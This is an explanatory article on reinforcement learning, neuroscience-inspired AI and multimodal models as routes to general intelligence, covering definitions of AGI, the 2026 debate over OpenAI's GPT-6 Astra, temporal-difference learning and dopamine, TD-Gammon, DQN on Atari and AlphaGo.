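# Reinforcement learning, neuroscience-inspired AI and large multimodal models as routes to general intelligence

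## General intelligence and the three proposed routes to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can. Most AI systems in history have been narrow, meaning that they handle one task or one family of tasks, however well they perform. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Legg said in a Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), that he wanted a name for the old dream of a thinking machine. A typical AI system at the time did only one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech.

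Three research programmes have offered a way to build such a machine.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it has just done. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system to obtain more reward. The argument for RL as a route to general intelligence is that almost any ability can help a system earn reward. A delivery robot rewarded for each parcel it hands over, for example, will earn more if it can read street signs and guess when people are at home. Nobody has to program those abilities separately if the environment is rich enough to make them useful and the algorithm is good enough to find them, but both conditions are hard to meet.

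The case for neuroscience-inspired AI is that the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so copying its principles, such as how it stores memories, looks safer than searching without a guide. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes a recent version of this argument. It says that AI is uneven partly because it lacks human abilities such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own performance, and that one remedy is to reproduce the mental processes behind human behaviour. It is hard to know what to copy, however. DeepMind's *Episode 1*, a podcast on AI and neuroscience, likens brains to birds' wings. Airliners have wings but no feathers, so the comparison supports copying some features of the brain but not others.

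The case for large multimodal models rests on the breadth of their training data. A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound or robot actions. In pre-training, it learns to predict a very large body of data before any training for particular tasks. Predicting well requires some understanding of whatever produced the data. Knowing chemistry, for example, helps a model predict the next line of a chemistry answer. A model that predicts a large share of what people write and film should therefore pick up some of every skill involved, though it is still unclear whether those skills extend beyond the data.

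DeepMind has worked on all three routes, and its researchers have disagreed about them in public. DeepMind's podcast episode *The road to AGI* (2022) explored reaching AGI by trial and error. The Next Web's *DeepMind: Reward may NOT be enough for AGI* (2022) described the lab as weighing "various pathways", though the article names only RL. David Silver, co-author of a 2021 paper called "Reward is enough", thought RL alone could lead to AGI. Raia Hadsell, the director of robotics, asked where the reward would come from. In *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, a forum post of transcribed extracts, Silver answered that almost any reward might work if the environment is complex enough, but added that this is a hypothesis with no guarantee.

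Legg supported the multimodal route in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, where he picked multimodality as the next big landmark. By December 2025 he expected progress to need both particular kinds of data to fix some weaknesses and new algorithms, such as a form of episodic memory, to fix others. Real systems also mix the routes, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible for their results.

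### How the systems learn

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function (one common choice turns negative values into zero). Many layers together can approximate very complicated functions. A network's abilities depend on the values of its weights, and a large model has billions of weights.

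Gradient descent finds those values. Engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. Calculus then gives the gradient: how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. It repeats this on batch after batch of examples.

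Attention is the component through which one part of the input draws information from other parts. It is the core of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Each piece of input, such as a word, yields a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the content it passes on), all of them lists of numbers. In symbols,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

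where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values of all the pieces, and $d$ is the length of a key. In words: compare every query with every key, scale the scores down, turn them into shares that add up to one (the softmax), and use the shares to take a weighted average of the values. In "the dog chased its tail", the query from "its" might match the key from "dog" and so pull in information about the dog. Nothing in the formula is specific to words. The pieces can be patches of an image or movements of a robot arm, which is much of the reason multimodal models are practical.

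RL trains the network through repeated interaction with an environment. An agent receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment returns a reward and a new observation, and over many rounds the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward expected from a situation, so that a good action can get credit before the reward arrives.

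Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how many steps are counted. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The standard fix is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $i$ steps away by $\gamma^i$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than 20 steps ahead.

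### What would count as general

Legg and Hutter built the most ambitious definition of intelligence out of that same loop. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally,

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

The left side, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$. On the right:

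- $\mu$ is one environment, with a goal built in through the rewards it hands out.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, so the sum covers infinitely many tasks.
- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1 everywhere, which removes the need to pick a discount rate.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. ($K$ and $V$ have nothing to do with the keys and values of attention.)

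The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with every extra bit of complexity. The weights must be unequal because equal weight can't be spread over an infinite list of environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next term, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

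Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score. Its $V$ is high for chess, but chess has a small weight and $V$ is low nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people modified it.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection seems fair, because very simple toy worlds carry most of the weight in the sum, while people mostly care about complicated ones. Given these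 problems, the formula is more useful for thinking about breadth than for measuring it.

DeepMind's scheme in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is closer to something a tester could use. It rates a system on performance (how well it does compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
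| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4 Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5 Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, ranks at the top for performance but is still narrow. A general system must reach the performance threshold on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in several steps, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their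 complaint that the original scheme allows only "narrow" or "general". This matters for RL in particular, because an agent that plays dozens of games and does nothing else fits neither category well.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) informally define an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, but the two standards differ. For programming, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with the median adult who can program, whereas the median adult overall cannot program at all. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They expect AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already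 are.

Legg would test his own version, "minimal AGI", in two stages. The system first attempts a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known. A team then spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. A single failure at either stage disqualifies it. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a profile that scores the system on each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

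### The "AGI era" dispute

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was less definite in other remarks. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that the word has become marketing. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves.

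Many experts disagreed with OpenAI's claim that the AGI era had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the benchmarks Brockman had cited, called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company's charter speaks of systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and she asked why economic value should set the threshold. OpenAI has also used "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, and at what. By contrast, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

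Very little of this disagreement was about what Astra can do, because two people could accept all its test results and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Walsh's standard resembles Legg's, under which one ordinary failure is enough to disqualify a system. Under the Levels scheme, a system can fail many tasks and still be a Competent AGI, as long as it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. The charter's standard is higher still, since Morris and colleagues match it to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

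In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that existing models were already generally intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that the four define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without any intelligence. His objection concerns how a system gets its results, which Morris and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition.

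### Whether people are general

All of these definitions except Legg and Hutter's use humans as the yardstick, but some researchers deny that humans are general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but plays poorly compared with programs that are not hard to write. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks and so meets no formal notion of generality.

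Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right about the sliver, but "can do what people can typically do" is still a meaningful target if people turn out to be specialists. "General" would just be a generous word for it. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best across all problems. The theorem gives every problem equal weight, and Legg and Hutter's measure does not, so the theorem is weaker support than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Their more useful proposal is to judge a system by how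 quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

### Four questions for every route

A high score on one benchmark cannot show that a route leads to generality. More specific evidence can.

1. Does one system gain breadth? A method that masters fifty games by training fifty separate networks is a general method, but each of the networks is narrow.
2. Does learning transfer? Transfer is improvement on one task or domain that results from training on another. A model may be broad only because its training covered everything in the test, so the telling cases are tasks that its developers held back.
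3. Does removing the ingredient hurt? An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure how much it contributed. Take out the RL stage, the brain-inspired module or the images, keep the data and computing power otherwise equal, and measure again. If performance holds up, the ingredient was not doing the work.
4. Do the results feed into more general systems? A narrow success might supply a method or training data for a broader model, or it might become a tool that the broader model calls on. Tool use is the harder case to judge. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, and they admit the awkward consequence, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on being handed a calculator.

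## Before 2013: learning from reward and models of the brain

For decades, many of the same people worked on both RL and neuroscience-inspired AI, which now look like separate routes. They wanted to understand how animals learn and to build machines that learn the same way. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in a 1948 report. When the machine had no instruction, it would choose at random, then make the choice permanent after a pleasure signal or cancel it after a pain signal.

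### Artificial neurons

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a small logical device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If two inputs count for 1 each, a unit with a threshold of 2 computes "and", while one with a threshold of 1 computes "or". These units did not learn. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other, which would let a network pick up regularities without being given correct answers. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 needed correct answers to learn from, because it changed its connections whenever its own answer was wrong. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces deep learning back to these three ideas.

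Computing "one or the other, but not both" requires more than one layer of such units. Training several layers requires working out how much each connection in the middle contributed to a wrong answer. Backpropagation does this with calculus, working backwards from the output one layer at a time, which gives the gradient used in gradient descent.

According to Hassabis and colleagues, the neuroscientists and cognitive scientists of the parallel distributed processing (PDP) group were the first to recognize what this meant for understanding intelligence. The group published its best-known work in 1986. Most AI programs of the time manipulated symbols one step at a time. The PDP group argued that thought emerges from many simple units working at once, and that a word or an idea corresponds to a pattern across many units. Language models still represent words in roughly this way, as long lists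 of numbers.

### Temporal-difference learning

A perceptron has to be given the right answers to learn, but an animal usually has to learn from the consequences of its actions. Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, thought that AI research had come to neglect learning from consequences. He suggested that every neuron adjusts itself to get more of something like pleasure and less of something like pain. The Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine the idea, with Andrew Barto as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton as his first doctoral student. Barto recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that it was "kind of a crazy idea", because researchers then treated neurons as logic gates.

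Barto and Sutton drew heavily on experiments in animal conditioning, and two effects explain much about the method they developed. In blocking, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows as before, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. The rat already fully expected the food, which suggests that learning depends on surprise. In second-order conditioning, an animal that has learned to value a light comes to value a tone that precedes the light, even if the tone never came with food, so a prediction of reward can work like a reward.

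Temporal-difference (TD) learning puts both effects into one rule:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $V(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of the future reward from situation $s$, $s'$ is the next situation, $r$ is the reward received on the way, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The TD error, $\delta$, measures how much better or worse the agent's prospects look one step later.

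Suppose an agent moves from A to B and receives no reward. Its estimates are $V(A)=0$ and $V(B)=0.8$, with a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Then

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0 = 0.72, \qquad V(A) \leftarrow 0 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.072$$

A has gained value because it leads somewhere good, even though the agent received no reward there. On the next visit the error is 0.648 and $V(A)$ rises to about 0.137. If $V(B)$ stays the same, $V(A)$ gradually approaches 0.72, where the error is zero and learning stops, as it does in blocking. Any situation that leads to A will gain value in turn, so value spreads backwards from the reward, as in second-order conditioning.

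Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects earlier estimates using later ones, without waiting for the final outcome. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing on move 20 can lower their estimate of the previous position immediately, before the game ends. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values in special cases. He also argued that for most real-world prediction problems the method needs less memory and less peak computation than conventional ones. The proofs did not cover multilayer neural networks.

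RL also had sources outside animal psychology. Arthur Samuel had used a form of TD learning in a checkers program in the 1950s, apparently without thinking of animals, and Barto and Sutton recognised the connection only afterwards. Control engineers had a separate tradition, dynamic programming, which calculates the best policy exactly but needs a complete description of the environment. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins describes connecting the two by imagining a small animal living inside such a problem without knowing its structure. His 1989 method, Q-learning, estimates a value for each action in each situation.

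### Dopamine and the TD error

When Barto and Sutton devised TD learning, nobody had found anything like $\delta$ in a brain. Evidence for it later came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, which recorded single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared these recordings with the algorithm in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the timing of the neurons' firing had changed.

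| Condition | What the dopamine neurons did | TD error, counting the juice as 1 and ignoring discounting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juice arrives without warning | burst just after the juice | 1 − 0 = +1 at the juice |
| Light predicts juice, juice arrives | burst at the light, no response to the juice | positive at the light, then 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Light predicts juice, no juice arrives | burst at the light, then a drop below the resting rate when the juice was due | positive at the light, then 0 − 1 = −1 |

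The missing juice is the most informative case, because a neuron that simply responded to reward would have had nothing to respond to. Firing dropped more than a second after the light, with no signal in between to mark when the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues inferred that dopamine neurons encode the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted, including its timing. Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons. Unpleasant events, such as a puff of air on the hand, did not cause the same bursts.

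The match has some gaps. The model needs a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light to reproduce the drop in firing, and Schultz and colleagues concede that almost nothing is known about how a brain might keep such a record. In another experiment, juice that came half a second early or late made the neurons fire again, but the drop in firing at the usual time appeared only when the juice was late. The simplest TD model would produce a drop in both cases, because early juice does not cancel the old prediction.

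Recordings also can't show that the bursts cause learning. Later experiments tested for causation by using flashes of light to trigger bursts in rats when an expected reward failed to come. The rats kept responding when they would normally have given up.

Journals were slow to accept the idea. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that an earlier paper on the primate work went through seven rejections before it appeared in 1996. It is nevertheless strong evidence, because Barto and Sutton had designed the algorithm before the dopamine data existed and so could not have fitted it to them. What it supports is fairly specific, though: brains use something like a TD error to learn about reward. Schultz and colleagues themselves thought that one broadcast number would be too little for realistic situations, since an animal that relied on it might learn to approach food when it was actually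 thirsty. (DeepMind later found that dopamine neurons also differ from one another in ways a single number misses.)

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM gave the first striking demonstration that TD learning could train a neural network on a hard problem. Backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ positions, far too many for a table of values. Searching many moves ahead doesn't work well either, because the dice give 21 possible rolls and each roll allows about 20 legal moves.

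TD-Gammon, which Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes in detail, learned to judge positions by self-play, meaning that it played against itself. The network took in a board position and estimated the chances of each side winning, with separate estimates for wins that count double. For every roll it scored the position after each legal move and picked the best. It then compared successive estimates and changed its weights by

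$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

where $Y_t$ is the estimate at step $t$. The first bracket is the TD error with no discount and no reward before the end of the game. The sum passes that error back to earlier positions, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the correction fades. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

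The network began with random weights and played terribly. Its first games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 in ordinary human play. Within a few thousand games it learned basic tactics such as hitting exposed pieces, and after tens of thousands it learned subtler ideas. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

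For the famous version of TD-Gammon, Tesauro supplemented self-play with Neurogammon's hand-designed features, which encoded expert concepts, and later with a short search ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. Version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie, who took the lead only in the last game. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For decades experts had opened a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting, which virtually disappeared from tournaments after the program rated another move higher.

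A method that could teach itself one difficult game looked as though it should be able to learn others. Early attempts at chess, Go and Othello gave encouraging results, but nothing comparable followed at the time. Tesauro's own analysis suggests that backgammon had made the problem easier in several ways:

- The dice push the players into varied positions. Without them, a self-taught program can settle into a narrow style that works only against itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go.
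- Even random play eventually finishes a game of backgammon, so the network always gets a result to learn from. In some other games, random players could go round in circles.
- Small changes to a backgammon position usually cause small changes in the chance of winning. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.
- Simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" already beat a typical human beginner, which gave the network a good base for learning exceptions. In chess and Go the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it.

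TD-Gammon is better evidence for the learning method than for generality, because the trained network played only backgammon and using the method elsewhere took new engineering. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson used the method to decide how much to bet on *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the team had to build models of human contestants because self-play would have led to situations that people rarely create. Tesauro also pointed out that a game program can generate unlimited practice, whereas a trading program may have only a fixed stock of past prices.

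### Fast and slow memory

Another weakness of neural networks was that learning something new could damage what they had learned before, because a network stores everything it learns in the same weights.

Even a network with two weights can lose an old answer when it learns a new one. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 1) with both weights at 0.5. If it is then trained only on a new example, which requires the answer 1 to the input (1, 0), gradient descent raises $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 1.5. Weights of 1 and 0 would give both correct answers, and the network would have found them if the two examples had alternated during training.

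Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and his co-authors published in 1995, explains how mammals might avoid the problem. McClelland had been a leading member of the PDP group, and the theory treats the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as something like a PDP network that changes its connections slowly. The hippocampus, a structure deeper in the brain, stores individual experiences quickly. McClelland explains in Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* that an animal can use a new memory from the hippocampus immediately, and that the hippocampus also replays the memory to the cortex mixed in with other experiences. This mixing has the same effect as alternating the two examples above. The theory also fits the fact that people with damage to the hippocampus often struggle to form new memories but keep many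 old ones.

McClelland revised the theory in 2016 with Dharshan Kumaran and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They argued that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows, and that replay may favour rewarding or surprising experiences. DeepMind had already applied the idea in experience replay, in which a game-playing agent stores its recent play and learns from it again later. This reduces forgetting during training, but it does not let a system keep learning after deployment without losing what it knew, an ability called continual learning. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that deep learning still "has to learn and then be frozen".

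### DeepMind's founding plan

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had studied the role of the hippocampus in memory and imagination. He and Legg met at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Its director, Peter Dayan, had co-written the 1997 dopamine paper.

Legg's work on universal intelligence had already defined the goal as earning reward across many environments, which made RL a natural framework, but the definition did not explain how to build a practical agent. Hassabis and colleagues argued for looking to neuroscience for a method, though they wrote in 2017 and their account may partly reflect hindsight. They pointed to the brain as the only working example of general intelligence, and argued that the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains very few that work. They wanted to borrow from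 systems neuroscience, the study of the brain's algorithms and overall organisation. They contrasted this with the Blue Brain Project, which attempted to reproduce neural circuits in detail.

They also thought engineers could use neuroscience to decide which existing methods deserved more effort. An algorithm that performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain is probably worth persisting with. TD learning is the best example, since the dopamine results gave researchers a reason to trust it beyond its record in games. Backpropagation is a counterexample, because a developer who insisted on evidence from the brain might have rejected the most useful training method in the field. Barto, who had trained multilayer networks with RL before backpropagation arrived, says that backpropagation was much faster, although he doubts that many people find it biologically plausible.

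DeepMind had a two-step plan, which Hassabis often summarised as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) describe the second step mainly as a scientific one, using AGI to understand the world. By their account, the company decided in 2016, after its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go, that its methods were ready for major scientific problems. It began the second step with narrow systems, while the first was still far from complete.

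## 2013–2020: Reinforcement learning in games

In 2013 a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih returned to the approach behind TD-Gammon. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team cited the backgammon result and asked what two decades of better hardware and larger networks might add to it. They tested their agent on the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. Atari games differ a lot (boxing, pinball, shooting down aliens), but a program can play all of them with the same joystick commands and use the change in score as its reward. DeepMind also had not designed the games, so it could not have tailored them to its agent.

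### The deep Q-network

The agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates action values. An action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as it can afterwards. Chris Watkins's Q-learning could store these values in a table, but an Atari screen can show far too many images for that, so DQN estimates them with a neural network.

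The network receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single screen wouldn't show which way a ball is moving. Convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image, turn the pixels into more useful features. The network then outputs one number for each possible joystick action, up to 18. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes picks one at random to keep discovering new possibilities.

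Training reduces this loss:

$$L(w)=\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';w^-)-Q(s,a;w)\Big)^2$$

The expression in the large brackets is a TD error for actions. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, the discount is 0.99, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 5. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. If the network estimated 5.5, the error is 0.45, and gradient descent moves the estimate up a little.

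The $w^-$ in the formula denotes the weights of the target network, an older copy of the network being trained. Without this copy, training could diverge. Successive screens look almost the same, so raising the value of one also raises the value of the next, which raises the target, and so on. Mnih's team refreshed the copy only once every 10,000 updates.

The other stabilising component was experience replay. The agent stored its last million steps and trained on small random samples of them. According to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), this helps because it mixes old and new experience, so the network doesn't train on a run of near-identical screens, and because it lets the agent learn from a rare event more than once. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off. DeepMind linked replay to complementary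 learning systems theory, but *Prioritized Experience Replay* traces the method to a 1992 paper by Lin, three years before that theory appeared, so the theory can't have been the only source of the idea.

### What DQN could and could not play

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues published DQN's results on 49 games in *Nature*. They used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. They scaled the scores so that 0% matched random play and 100% matched a professional games tester. DQN reached at least 75% on 29 of the 49 games. It trained on about 38 days' worth of play on each game, whereas the tester had practised for about two hours.

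DQN failed badly at some games. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints the original scores, which include 278% on Name This Game but 5.4% on Gravitar, 2.5% on Private Eye and zero points on Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring anything. An agent that explores by pressing random buttons almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got substantially better results on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye by starting the agent from points a human player had already reached. This supports the explanation that DQN failed because it explored poorly, though a person had done much of the exploring in their experiment.

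A high score did not always mean that the agent had learned the game in general, either. The Atari emulator is deterministic: the same actions from the same start always give the same result. An agent can therefore do well partly by learning one good route. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested DQN both from the usual start and from positions taken from a human expert's games. These are some of the results on the human scale:

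| Game | Usual start | Start from human play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | 452% | 478% |
| Assault | 246% | 685% |
| Asterix | 70% | −0.5% |
| Bank Heist | 58% | 25% |
| Amidar | 44% | 8% |
| Alien | 43% | 7% |

The rules and graphics were the same in both tests, but on Asterix the agent went from respectable play to slightly worse than random. The comparison is imperfect because games from human positions could last 30 minutes rather than five, which may explain the higher score on Assault.

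The $\max$ in DQN's loss tends to pick out whichever action the network has overestimated. If three actions are each worth 1 and the estimates are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, the target uses 1.3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another. In tests that started from positions reached by human players, this raised the score on Asterix from 125 points to 5,285, and further tuning raised it to 16,837, more than twice the human score. On Alien, the change raised the score only from 570 to 622, compared with a human score of 6,371.

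### AlphaGo

DQN reacts to the current screen without looking ahead, which is a serious weakness in board games. Go is especially hard to search because it has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Programmers had also never found a good formula for judging a Go position. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) dealt with both problems by training networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

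1. They trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server. It learned to predict the expert's next move 57% of the time, when the best earlier result was 44%.
2. They improved a copy of that network through self-play, rewarding it with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They had the improved network play itself again and trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position. They took 30 million positions, each from a different game, because an earlier value network that had trained on whole human games had memorised their results.

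During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones most. It evaluated new positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. The policy network that imitated humans worked better in this search than the stronger one from self-play, so the finished program still relied on human data. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of good moves, whereas RL had concentrated on a single best one.

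AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It combined the policy and value networks into one and dropped the simulated games from the search. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

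Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that RL systems can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the network design had changed too. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, a more modern type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. (A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.)

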